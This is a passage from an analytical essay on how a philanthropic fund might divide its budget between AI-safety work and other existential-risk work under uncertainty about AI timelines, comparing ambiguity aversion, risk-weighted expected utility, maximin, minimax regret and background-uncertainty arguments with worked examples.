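In her $200 example, where each $100 adds either 1 or 2 to the total good, suppose each charity's chance of the better result could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Giving all $200 to one charity then has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5. If both charities could have the low probability at once, splitting the money has the same range and so gains nothing. But if the two probabilities must add up to one, a low chance for one charity means a high chance for the other, and the split has an expected value of exactly 3. The worst-case rule then prefers splitting, because the expected value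 of giving everything to one charity could be as low as 2.5.

The probabilities of EARLY and LATE add up to one, so splitting funds between AI work and other work can reduce a funder's exposure to ambiguity about timelines. It doesn't reduce exposure to ambiguity about whether the grants will work. Doubts about an AI research group don't limit how much the funder can doubt a vaccine programme, and both could turn out worse than expected.

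### Counting what the fund adds

If AI work gets a share *x* of the budget, the fund adds 1 + 9*x* in EARLY and 6 − 4*x* in LATE. When *x* is below 5/13, the fund does less good in EARLY than in LATE. If the probability of EARLY can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the fund's expected value is then lowest at 0.6, where it equals 3 + 3.8*x* and rises with *x*. When *x* is above 5/13, the fund does less good in LATE, so its expected value is lowest at 0.2, where it equals 5 − 1.4*x* and falls as *x* rises.

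The worst-case rule therefore gives AI work 5/13 of the budget, or 38%. At that share the fund adds about 4.46 in both states, so its expected value is the same for every probability in the set.

If the probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule puts all the money into AI work, because every extra dollar for AI work raises the expected value when the probability is above 4/13, or about 0.31. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, putting everything into AI work beats every other split on both standards. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, which kind of work is better depends on the probability, and the 38% split wins only on the subjective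 standard.

AI work gets 38% of the budget as long as the range of probabilities for EARLY includes 4/13 (about 0.308). The split wouldn't change if the forecasters all became more confident in EARLY and the range moved from 0.2–0.6 to 0.3–0.7, or if it moved down to 0.1–0.5. But if new evidence ruled out only the probabilities below 0.31, AI work would get the whole budget, even though the highest forecast had stayed the same.

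Difference-making risk aversion gave the same 38%. At a probability of 0.5, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives the better of the fund's two states a weight of 0.25 and the worse one 0.75. The worst-case rule with a range of 0.25 to 0.75 gives the same scores, so an outsider who saw only the budget couldn't tell whether the board disliked risk or distrusted the forecasts.

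Under alpha-maximin, the fund keeps the hedge only if it is very pessimistic. When AI work has more than 5/13 of the budget, the fund evaluates the split using a probability of 0.2 + 0.4 × alpha for EARLY. This probability exceeds 4/13 when alpha is above about 0.27, and the fund then gives AI work the whole budget. A fund with an alpha of 0.4 is ambiguity-averse by Buchak's definition, but it would choose the same budget as one that averaged the two ends of the range.

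The smooth model divides the fund, but the shares depend on how strong the aversion to ambiguity is. Suppose the fund trusts two forecasters equally, and one says 0.2 and the other 0.6. Let *φ*(*v*) = −*e*^(−*kv*), where a higher *k* means stronger aversion. The second column below shows how much caution each *k* implies by giving the value the fund would put on a project whose expected value is 3 according to one forecaster and 5 according to the other.

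| *k* | Value of "3 or 5" | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 4.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.76 | 77% |
| 1 | 3.57 | 58% |
| 2 | 3.34 | 48% |
| 10 | 3.07 | 40% |

As *k* rises, AI work's share falls towards the 38% it gets under the worst-case rule. If *k* is 1, AI work gets 58% when the fund's trust in the second forecaster is 50%, 65% when that trust is 60%, and 50% when it is 40%. A fund using this rule has to change its budget whenever its opinion of the forecasters changes.

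Whichever forecaster is right, the hedge has a lower expected value than the best split for that forecaster's probability. The loss is about 11% if the true probability is 0.2, 14% if it is 0.4 and 34% if it is 0.6.

Doubts about the effectiveness of AI work can, oddly, lead the fund to spend more on it. If the fund suspects that its AI work may be only half as effective as the example assumes, then under the worst-case rule it must assume that this is so. This raises the share that equalises the two states from 38% to 56% and the break-even probability from 0.31 to 0.56. With a probability range of 0.2 to 0.6, the fund would then increase its spending on AI work.

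### Counting the total chance of survival

The fund no longer hedges if it is averse to ambiguity in humanity's total chance of survival. Without the fund, that chance is 70% in EARLY and 90% in LATE. EARLY is the worse world whatever the fund does, so the expected value is always lowest at the highest probability of EARLY.

With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, the fund therefore acts as if the probability were 0.6 and gives everything to AI work. This raises the worst-case chance of survival from 78% to 78.068%, compared with 78.045% for the 38% split and 78.03% for giving everything to other work. If the background were reversed and LATE were the worse world, the fund would act as if the probability were 0.2 and give everything to other work, even though its grants would be just as effective in each state as before.

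The 38% split was possible because the fund could make its own contribution the same in both states. To hedge the same way here, it would have to make humanity's total chance of survival the same in both states, and those chances start 20 percentage points apart. Putting the whole budget into AI work narrows that gap by only 0.08 points. If returns stayed linear, the fund would need 250 times as much money to close the gap, and survival would then be 95% likely in either state.

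Buchak notes that an ambiguity-averse donor may prefer not to split their money if one charity reduces ambiguity that already exists in the world, as AI work does. If the fund did nothing, the expected chance of survival would range from 78% to 86%. Spending everything on AI work would narrow that range very slightly, while spending everything on other work would widen it.

Greaves and colleagues make a similar point with an election example. Catalina can improve her country's welfare after the election if she has a good relationship with the winning party, but she has to build it before the vote. The two parties seem equally likely to win, but the probabilities are very unclear. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own impact, she should befriend both parties, so that she can do the same amount of good whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about how well the country does, she should concentrate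 on the party that would govern worse.

Softening the maximin rule doesn't restore the split in funding. Under alpha-maximin, the fund acts as if the probability were 0.6 − 0.4 × alpha, so AI work gets everything unless alpha is above about 0.73, which would make the fund strongly ambiguity-seeking. With two equally trusted forecasters, the smooth model also gives everything to AI work at any level of ambiguity aversion.

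The next table shows AI work's share under the worst-case rule, with linear and with square-root returns.

| Range for EARLY | Added survival, linear | Added survival, square root | Total survival, linear | Total survival, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 38% | 28% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 38% | 34% | 100% | 84% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 38% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 84% |

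With square-root returns, a fund that counts total survival maximises expected value using the top of its range. A fund that counts only what it adds usually uses the bottom, but never gives AI work less than 28%. Two boards with the same forecasts, grants and dislike of ambiguity could therefore differ widely, with one giving AI work 34% and the other 84%. Only the first column, which assumes linear returns and a fund that counts only what it adds, contains anything like a fixed share for both kinds of work.

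### Steady programmes and existential insurance

Ambiguity aversion can also affect whether a donor supports existential-risk work at all. When Buchak's three programmes add the same expected value, risk aversion favours existential insurance over the steady programme and the existential lottery, while ambiguity aversion on its own favours the steady programme.

Suppose the central estimate is that the insurance lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, but the true figure could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points. In Buchak's units, the insurance adds between 0.5 and 1.5 to expected utility, while the steady programme is sure to add 1. The insurance is worth 0.5 under the worst-case rule and 0.75 under alpha-maximin with an alpha of 0.25.

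If the lottery's effect is equally uncertain, its value falls by the same amount. These rules average over outcomes before adjusting for ambiguity, so it doesn't matter whether an improvement with a vague probability comes in a terrible world or a wonderful one. Buchak finds it surprising that only an ambiguity-averse donor can rank the steady programme first. Many people who prefer proven health charities call themselves risk-averse, but on her analysis a dislike of vague probabilities explains their preference better.

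For a donor who is both risk-averse and ambiguity-averse, risk aversion favours the insurance, while ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme. With the earlier 5% probabilities and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the insurance adds 1.91 to REU at the central estimate but only 0.95 at the lowest, compared with 1.00 for the steady programme. A donor who combined REU with the worst-case rule would therefore narrowly prefer the steady programme, but would switch to the insurance if the lowest credible estimate were 0.53 points instead of 0.5.

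Buchak's comparison treats the programme's effect as ambiguous and the original chance of catastrophe as known. Greaves and colleagues point out that humanity's extinction risk is already extremely unclear, and they see no particular reason to think that work on extinction risk makes the total more ambiguous rather than less. The usual argument for health charities therefore depends on caring about ambiguity in one's own impact, as does Duffy's model, which uses a range of effect estimates. Greaves and colleagues add that a health charity's effects on the distant future may be at least as hard to estimate as those of work to prevent extinction.

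A fund already committed to reducing existential risk is choosing between two kinds of insurance. Ambiguity about their effectiveness counts against the one with vaguer estimates but gives the fund no reason to divide its money.

### How two cautious donors can save fewer lives

Greaves and colleagues find that difference-making ambiguity aversion, unlike difference-making risk aversion, need not lead a donor to choose stochastically dominated options. A donor who follows alpha-maximin will prefer one option to another if it dominates the other according to every probability in the set.

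This makes ambiguity aversion a better defence of the 38% share than risk aversion is. A fund that is certain of a 0.5 probability and still chooses 38% makes extinction more likely by its own estimate. If it instead considers probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6, no other split gives a higher chance of survival under every probability in that range, so the fund isn't knowingly making the world worse.

But difference-making ambiguity aversion can still cause strong collective defeat, the problem that Rio and Renzo had. Suppose Bussaba and Rochana can each bet on a ball from either Ellsberg's known urn or the unknown one. Bussaba wins if the ball is black, and Rochana wins if it is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does good equivalent to saving 10.5 lives.

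If the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% black, each woman chooses the known urn if her alpha is below about 0.38. Exactly one of them will win, so together they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, so together they would certainly have done the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives.

Each woman faces an ambiguous bet, but there is no ambiguity about what the two bets achieve together. If they disliked ambiguity only in the total number of lives saved, they wouldn't have this problem, because once one had chosen the unknown urn, the other would have good reason to choose it too. As with risk aversion, the problem matters less for funds responding to AI timelines, because they all face the same state of the world.

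### Changing plans and refusing free information

A fund has to revise its budget as forecasts come in, and ambiguity aversion can lead it to revise badly. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the preferences in Ellsberg's experiment look reasonable only in one-off choices. Over a series of choices, those preferences can lead people to reverse their own plans, let money they have already spent affect their decisions, or turn down free information.

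Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A woman who follows the worst-case rule will win 10 if a yellow ball is drawn, and can choose black or red as a second winning colour. She chooses red, because the red and yellow balls total 80, while the black and yellow balls might total only 40.

She then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The probability that it is black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability that it is red is between 0 and 2/3. Black has the better worst case, so she wants to switch. If she doesn't foresee this, she might pay a small fee for a game in which she plans to choose red, but then switch to black and end up with a bet she could have had for free. If she does foresee it, she will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

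The fund can face the same problem. Suppose it is sure that the probability of EARLY is 0.5, and it counts only the survival it adds. A forecaster offers to say for free whether she expects EARLY or LATE. The fund has no idea how accurate she is, and thinks that in either state she could be right as rarely as 20% of the time or as often as 80%.

If she says EARLY, the probability of EARLY becomes her accuracy, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If she says LATE, it becomes one minus her accuracy, which has the same range. Either way, the worst-case rule makes the fund cut the share it gives to AI work from 100% to 38%. Judged by the original probability of 0.5, that lowers the fund's expected value from 6 to 4.46. By its own standards, the fund would do better to spend up to a quarter of its budget to avoid hearing her answer.

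The problem remains even if the fund counts total survival. If it is sure that the probability of EARLY is 0.25, it starts with all its money in other work. Whatever the forecaster then says, the top of the fund's probability range for EARLY rises to 0.57, and it moves everything to AI work.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results come from a trade-off that anyone sensitive to ambiguity has to make. People who maximize expected utility carry out the plans they make, and they decide each step by looking only at what can still happen. Someone who wants to be free to take any attitude to ambiguity must give up at least one of these two properties.

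Siniscalchi would give up the first. He thinks a person should predict what they will want later and choose the best plan that they will actually follow. He denies that such a person dislikes information. They turn it down only when it would lead them to abandon the plan they now think best, and they do so to commit themselves to that plan. If they could bind themselves in some other way, information would never hurt, because they could commit to ignoring it. By this reasoning, the fund should listen to the forecaster if it can first sign grant agreements that it can't later undo.

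Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment makes sense against an opponent, or against a craving for cigarettes. But they think a person can simply change how they reason about uncertainty once they see where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that some people will have thought about the consequences and kept their preferences anyway, so calling them irrational would only express the critics' own taste for consistency.

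Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff would give up the second property. They let people revise their beliefs in whatever way makes the original plan still look best. The fund would then stay with AI work, but its view of the forecaster's accuracy would depend on whether her forecast supported that plan. If she says EARLY, the fund would have to ignore the possibility that she is right less than 31% of the time. If she says LATE, it would have to ignore the possibility that she is right more than 69% of the time.

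This approach also leads to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result about sunk costs. In a version of their urn game, the woman can pay 3 in advance to win 10 if the ball is yellow. If she pays and the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red. If the price is too high and she doesn't pay, she bets on black, even though the odds and prizes are by then identical. Siniscalchi doesn't find this example especially compelling, but he shares some of the critics' unease about letting past choices affect beliefs.

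A third approach, from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, keeps both properties by limiting which sets of probabilities a person may hold. The fund would have to use a range of 0.2 to 0.8 both before and after it met the forecaster. It would then give AI work 38% in both cases and have no reason to avoid her. But it would have to act from the start as if it did not know the probability was 0.5, only because a forecaster of unknown skill was about to give an opinion. The method also requires knowing in advance what information will arrive and when, and a fund following AI forecasts does not know this.

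Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people prefer the urn with known odds in Ellsberg's experiment out of habit. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, so caution is sensible, and people carry it over to experiments in which nobody can cheat. If they are right, the habit is a poor guide to timelines, since nobody is choosing the arrival date of transformative AI to work against a funder. A funder could still reject a single probability because the evidence doesn't support one, but would need a separate reason to plan for the least favourable of the plausible probabilities.

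## Maximin and minimax regret

An ambiguity-averse funder works with a range of probabilities for EARLY, but maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities for the states. A funder using either rule lists the states that could occur and works out how each split of the budget would do in each one.

Maximin selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best choice in that state.

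The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, compares an option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with one that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first. If both options do badly in the same state, the first has a maximum regret of 5, in the good state, and the second has a maximum regret of 1, in the bad state, so minimax regret selects the second. Sunstein thinks the choice should depend on what the numbers stand for. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much more attractive.

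Maximin is an extreme form of two rules already discussed. It gives the same result as the worst-case rule when the range of probabilities is 0 to 1, and as risk-weighted expected utility when the risk function turns every probability below 1 into 0. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* likewise traces the focus on worst cases to either ambiguity aversion or risk avoidance.

### Three ways to find the worst case

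If the cases are final outcomes, the worst case is extinction. No grant can guarantee survival, so extinction is possible under every split, and all splits tie under maximin.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that maximin has an implausible implication. Since humanity can't eliminate existential risk completely, he wrote, maximin would mean choosing whatever brings the greatest benefit on the assumption that extinction is about to happen. He concluded that under this rule everyone ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow. A fund that followed maximin in this sense would stop trying to prevent extinction and pay for whatever made humanity's last years more pleasant.

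Bostrom preferred a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following it in the example means choosing the split with the highest expected value, which requires a probability for EARLY. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that even maxipok is too narrow, because many projects can affect the long-term future without changing existential risk. It accepts that focusing exclusively on existential risk would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups of very different value, as the example assumes.

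A fund could instead treat EARLY and LATE as the cases and rank them by humanity's total chance of survival. EARLY is then the worst case under every split, so a fund using maximin would give everything to AI work, raising the chance of survival in EARLY from 70% to 70.10%. It would do this however unlikely EARLY was. If the probability of EARLY were 1%, the fund would lose 65% of the expected value it could have had.

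If the fund ranks the two states by how much good its own spending does in each, the split determines which state is worse. AI work again gets 5/13 of the budget, or 38%, whatever the forecast, because at that share the fund does equal good in both states.

| What the fund ranks | Worst case | AI share, linear returns | AI share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | Extinction | Any | Any |
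| Total chance of survival in each state | EARLY | 100% | 99% |
| Survival added in each state | The state where the fund adds less | 38% | 28% |

The last two rows still use probabilities within each state, such as the 70% chance of survival in EARLY. A fund that thinks it knows those figures but knows nothing about the odds of EARLY needs to explain why it can estimate one but not the other. The chance that humanity survives an early transition to advanced AI is surely at least as hard to estimate as the date of the transition.

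### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every choice. The political philosopher John Rawls used it to argue for his principles of justice. But, as Sunstein explains, he thought it plausible only when people lack reliable probabilities, care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. He argued that when all three hold and the threat is realistic, society should take precautions against the worst case. He illustrated this with a choice between an option that yields either $100 or a bullet and one that yields either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions, partly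 because the cost of stabilising emissions looked manageable compared with the possible damage.

The fund's choice only partly meets the condition about probabilities. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) observes that the likelihood of catastrophes such as runaway AI or a pandemic caused by a novel virus is often difficult or impossible to quantify. But Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything about the odds, from bounded uncertainty, in which the probability lies within a known range. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare. A fund whose forecasters put the probability of EARLY between 0.2 and 0.6 has bounded uncertainty, and maximin ignores those bounds.

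The fund also cares a great deal about what it would give up. Spending everything on AI work instead of other work lowers the chance of survival in LATE by 0.04 percentage points. The fund would be giving up protection from one catastrophe to get protection from another, whereas Gardiner's chooser gives up $50 to avoid a bullet.

Extinction is an outcome one could hardly accept, but the fund can't rule it out by rejecting an option. In Gardiner's example, the careful choice removes any chance of being shot, whereas in EARLY the fund can only choose between a 70.01% and a 70.10% chance of survival. EARLY clearly satisfies only the condition that the threats are realistic.

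*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that climate policy faces a similar problem. Rawls imagined a choice between two well-defined alternatives, one with an acceptable worst case. The paper objects that nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, and that measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own. If so, policymakers have to weigh those risks against the risks of climate change, which the precautionary principle had seemed to make unnecessary. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution is.

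### Sunstein's limited defence of maximin

Economists often object that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Nobody would accept a near-certainty of misery to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of something slightly worse. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the odds, whereas defenders of maximin have in mind cases where they don't.

Milton Friedman and others replied that people always act as if they had probabilities, which an observer can work out from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could do the same from how his two dogs respond to cars and mysterious noises, yet the dogs can still be facing real uncertainty. Likewise, a fund's budget may imply some probability of EARLY without giving the board any reason to believe it.

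Sunstein takes the drawbacks of maximin more seriously. He imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser hazards of known probability. Some of the lesser hazards are extremely bad and 90% likely. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes first, and might have nothing left after dealing with even one of them.

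He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule sacrifices little. If the fund ranks states by total survival, the worst cases of its two undivided budgets differ by 0.09 percentage points. Following maximin sacrifices 0.04 points in LATE, nearly half that difference, so the fund's choice doesn't fit his description.

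His earlier article *Maximin* judges the rule generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them. EARLY meets this condition at a probability of 0.5, where maximising expected value already gives everything to AI work. Ranking states by total survival changes the linear budget only when the probability of EARLY is below 4/13, or about 31%, so the fund would need maximin only if it had reason to think EARLY fairly unlikely.

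### Deriving the minimax-regret split

Minimax regret gives a different answer because it measures each split against what the fund could have achieved. In EARLY, the best choice is to spend everything on AI work, which adds 10. A fund that gives AI work a share *x* adds 1 + 9*x*, so its regret is

10 − (1 + 9*x*) = 9(1 − *x*).

In LATE, the best choice is to spend everything on other work, which adds 6. The fund adds 6 − 4*x*, so its regret is 4*x*. Raising *x* reduces regret in EARLY and increases it in LATE. The larger regret is therefore smallest when the two are equal, at 9(1 − *x*) = 4*x*, so *x* = 9/13, or about 69%.

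| AI share | Regret in EARLY | Regret in LATE | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 38% | 5.54 | 1.54 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 69% | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With 69% in AI work, the fund adds 7.23 in EARLY and 3.23 in LATE. If EARLY has a probability of 0.5, the expected value is 5.23, 13% less than the 6 from spending everything on AI work. The 38% split loses twice as much. The 69% share also stays the same whatever the probability of EARLY.

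Minimax regret gives the same share whether the fund cares about the whole world or only about its own contribution. Regret is the best possible result minus the actual one, and the background chance of survival (70% in EARLY, 90% in LATE) is part of both, so it cancels out. Board members who disagree about which of the two to be cautious about could therefore still agree on this budget, whereas maximin would give them 100% or 38%, depending on which they chose.

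This cancellation depends on valuing every added point of survival chance equally. If the fund instead measured value by the logarithm of the survival chance it adds, minimax regret would give AI work 57%. If it used the logarithm of the total chance of survival, AI work would get 74%.

Minimax regret also responds sensibly to new evidence about how effective the grants are. If AI work added 12 in EARLY instead of 10, its share would rise to 73%. If it were only half as effective in both states, its share would fall to 44%. Maximin applied to the fund's own effect moves the budget in the wrong direction in both cases, as do the earlier rules that led to the 38% split.

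With square-root returns, the minimax-regret share is 68%, almost the same as before. Using this share loses only 0.3% of the attainable expected value at a probability of 0.5, and less than 5% at any probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A fund facing returns like these could therefore adopt the rule for its simplicity, even if it didn't accept the reasoning behind it.

### Manski's case for diversification

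The economist Charles Manski has developed the general version of this result. He considers a planner who must assign a population to two treatments without knowing which is better. If treatment B could beat A by at most *M*(B), and A could beat B by at most *M*(A), then Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the minimax-regret share for B as

*M*(B) / [*M*(A) + *M*(B)].

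AI work beats other work by 9 in EARLY, and other work beats AI work by 4 in LATE, so the formula gives AI work 9/13 of the funding. Both treatments get some funding whenever either could be the better one. Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, shows that minimax regret also divides the population in a large class of other problems.

Manski argues for dividing because it limits two kinds of error. A planner who gives everyone treatment A can't wrongly use B when A is better, but will give everyone the worse treatment if B is better. Dividing the population guarantees some mistakes but prevents the largest ones. Manski values a policy with a small maximum regret because it is never far from the best choice in any state.

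*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) describes a hypothetical disease called x-pox that infects everybody and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. If a health agency gives everybody the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half are certain to live. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

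The analogy with the fund is imperfect because x-pox can leave half of humanity alive, while extinction leaves no one. Dividing the budget guarantees only a modestly better chance of survival. Suppose the fund described states in enough detail to determine what its grants would accomplish. In one state, humanity survives only if the whole budget goes to AI work, and in another only if it all goes to other work. Every split would then lose the entire future in at least one state, so all splits would tie, as they do under maximin over final outcomes. The 69% share, like the 38% share, arises only because the fund values a higher chance of survival in itself.

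Manski notes a related limit in climate policy. Governments can apply different emissions rules to different firms, but they can't confine the consequences to those firms, because everyone shares the same planet.

Dividing the money also helps a planner learn. In one of Manski's illustrations, a school district knows that students on its usual curriculum complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school. Under a new programme, the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The new programme could raise the average by at most 1.3 grades or lower it by at most 2.7, so it gets 1.3/4 of the students, or 32.5%. After a year, 90% of the students in the new programme have completed their first grade. The district now knows that the programme's average will be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40%. It reaches 100% once the full results show that the new programme is better.

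A fund could likewise revise its budget as it learned how well its research groups performed. But it would learn more slowly than a school district, because it would almost never see whether a grant had prevented an extinction.

### Adding a state or an option

Neither rule can give an unlikely state less weight than a likely one, so the result depends on which states the fund lists. The next table adds one invented state at a time to EARLY and LATE. In the first, a disaster destroys humanity whatever anyone does. In the second, AI progress stalls, the background chance of survival is 95%, and other work adds 27 while AI work adds nothing. In the third, an engineered pandemic leaves a 5% chance of survival, and each kind of work adds as much as it does in LATE.

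| State added | AI share, maximin on total survival | AI share, maximin on added survival | AI share, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 38% | 69% |
| Unavoidable disaster | Any | Any | 69% |
| AI progress stalls | 100% | 38% | 25% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0% | 38% | 69% |

Maximin is useless if one of the possible states is an unavoidable disaster, because every split does equally badly in that state. Minimax regret is unaffected, because every split has zero regret there. But it is very sensitive to states in which one kind of work is extraordinarily valuable. The possibility of a stall cuts the AI share from 69% to 25%, even if the chance of a stall is one in a million.

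The fund could reply by adopting Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic and leaving far-fetched states off the list. But Sunstein points out that if people can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they can assign it at least some kind of probability. The fund would then be using probabilities after all, and crudely. If it listed only states with a probability above 1%, a stall at 1.1% would count as much as EARLY, while a stall at 0.9% wouldn't count at all.

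Under minimax regret, a new option can also change how the fund divides its budget even if the fund doesn't take it. Suppose somebody offers to build a network of shelters that would cost the whole budget, add 12 in LATE and add nothing in EARLY. The best possible result in LATE rises from 6 to 12, so the regret there from giving AI work a share *x* becomes 6 + 4*x*. The largest regret is smallest when this equals the regret in EARLY, which happens when *x* is 3/13, or 23%, and both regrets are 6.92. The fund turns down the shelters because building them has a regret of 10 in EARLY, but it still moves nearly half its budget from AI work to pandemics and arms control.

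Somebody who cares about missed opportunities could reply that this is reasonable. With the shelters as an option, the fund could have done far more good in LATE than it had realised, so doing badly there is a bigger failure. But the grants the fund makes are no more effective than before, and comparing its budget with a rejected proposal does not help anyone who dies in LATE. Maximin avoids this problem because an option's worst case doesn't depend on what else is available.

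### Bringing probabilities back in

The broader objection is that the fund ignores evidence about how likely each state is. It would keep 69% of its budget in AI work whether every forecaster put the probability of EARLY at 0.05 or at 0.95, and would lose 40% of the attainable expected value in the first case and 27% in the second. The reports that changed many forecasts in 2026 would affect its allocation only if they ruled out a state or changed estimates of what the grants could achieve.

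Manski's defence is that a planner should use a probability only when it is credible. His "law" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, and he thinks researchers often make strong assumptions because people reward definite answers. A figure of 0.5 that a board chose by taking the midpoint of forecasters' estimates might well be an assumption of this kind.

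Treating every state as equally likely wouldn't solve the problem. Sunstein calls that approach essentially arbitrary, and in the example the probabilities depend on how finely the fund divides the future. With two states, EARLY gets a probability of 1/2. If the fund divides LATE into three periods, EARLY gets only 1/4, and the linear fund moves all its money from AI work to other work. Maximin and minimax regret both avoid this, because splitting a state into several with the same results changes neither the worst case nor the largest regret.

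A fund can also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities, treating each probability as a state and comparing expected values. The expected value of AI work exceeds that of other work by 13*p* − 4, where *p* is the probability of EARLY. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, AI work could be up to 3.8 better or 1.4 worse, so its share under Manski's formula is 3.8/5.2, or 73%.

This version uses the evidence and excludes probabilities that no forecaster takes seriously, but the share it recommends now depends on the range of probabilities. Moving the range down to 0.1–0.5 gives AI work 48% of the budget, and moving it up to 0.3–0.7 gives it 98%. With a range of 0.4–0.6, AI work gets the whole budget because it is better at every probability in the range.

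## One fund among many in an uncertain world

So far the fund has divided its budget as if it were the only donor. That is reasonable if it cares only about the difference it makes, but not if it is risk-averse about how the world turns out, which also depends on what others give and on existing dangers. In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018) compares the risk-averse fund's choice to choosing an investment for a retirement account. A young saver cares about her total wealth at retirement, so she has to consider her other assets too.

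Buchak's argument for splitting a gift between two equally promising charities assumes a flat background. She describes three situations in which a risk-averse donor may do better by giving everything to one charity: when that charity insures against an existing danger, when the background is so uncertain that the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates, and when other donors already favour the other charity.

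### Insurance against an existing danger

In Buchak's example of insurance, two charities distribute vitamins. Charity A's vitamins work against a disease that may or may not be present, and charity B's improve the lives of people who are already healthy. The disease would reduce the total good by 3. Suppose it has an even chance of being present, and that each $100 adds 2 if the charity's vitamins work and 1 if they don't. A's work only if the disease is present, and B's only if it is absent. A donor with $200 then has these options:

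| Gift | Total if disease is present | Total if disease is absent | REU with *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to A | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| $100 to each | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| $200 to B | −1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The average total is 1.5 in every row. If the disease did no damage, the split would guarantee a total of 3 and score highest. With the damage included, giving everything to A is the better hedge because it does the most good when things are worst.

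In the running example, AI work corresponds to charity A if the fund wants to raise the lower of the two survival chances. If the fund ranks only final outcomes, both kinds of work are insurance.

### How a wide background creates dominance

Tarsney shows that uncertainty about the rest of the world can require a cautious person to accept a gamble. He imagines an action with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, the action doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing carries no risk of a loss.

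The world's total value is the gamble's outcome plus the value of everything else, which nobody knows. Suppose we count value in whole lives and pick any level, such as 1,000. The gamble lifts the total to at least 1,000 if everything else is worth 998 or 999 and the gamble succeeds. It drops the total below 1,000 if everything else is worth exactly 1,000 and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, so if 998, 999 and 1,000 are about equally likely too, the gamble is about twice as likely to lift the total to that level as to drop it below. If the same is true at every other level, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing. REU never ranks a dominated option higher, so even a very risk-averse person who follows it must accept the gamble.

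The argument needs four conditions:

- The background must be independent of which option the person chooses and of how that option turns out.
- The value of the option and the value of the background must add together.
- The probability of very good or very bad backgrounds must not fall away too fast. An exponential decline is slow enough, but the decline of a normal distribution is too fast.
- The background must be widely spread compared with what is at stake in the choice.

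The condition about extreme backgrounds is less demanding than it sounds. If the background followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the gamble would fail to dominate only because of outcomes more than about 480 standard deviations below the average. Anyone who refused it for that reason would be relying on extremely improbable events. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) gives an example in which a background that is 99% normal, with a standard deviation of $3,525, is enough to make taking a bet with even chances of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate refusing it.

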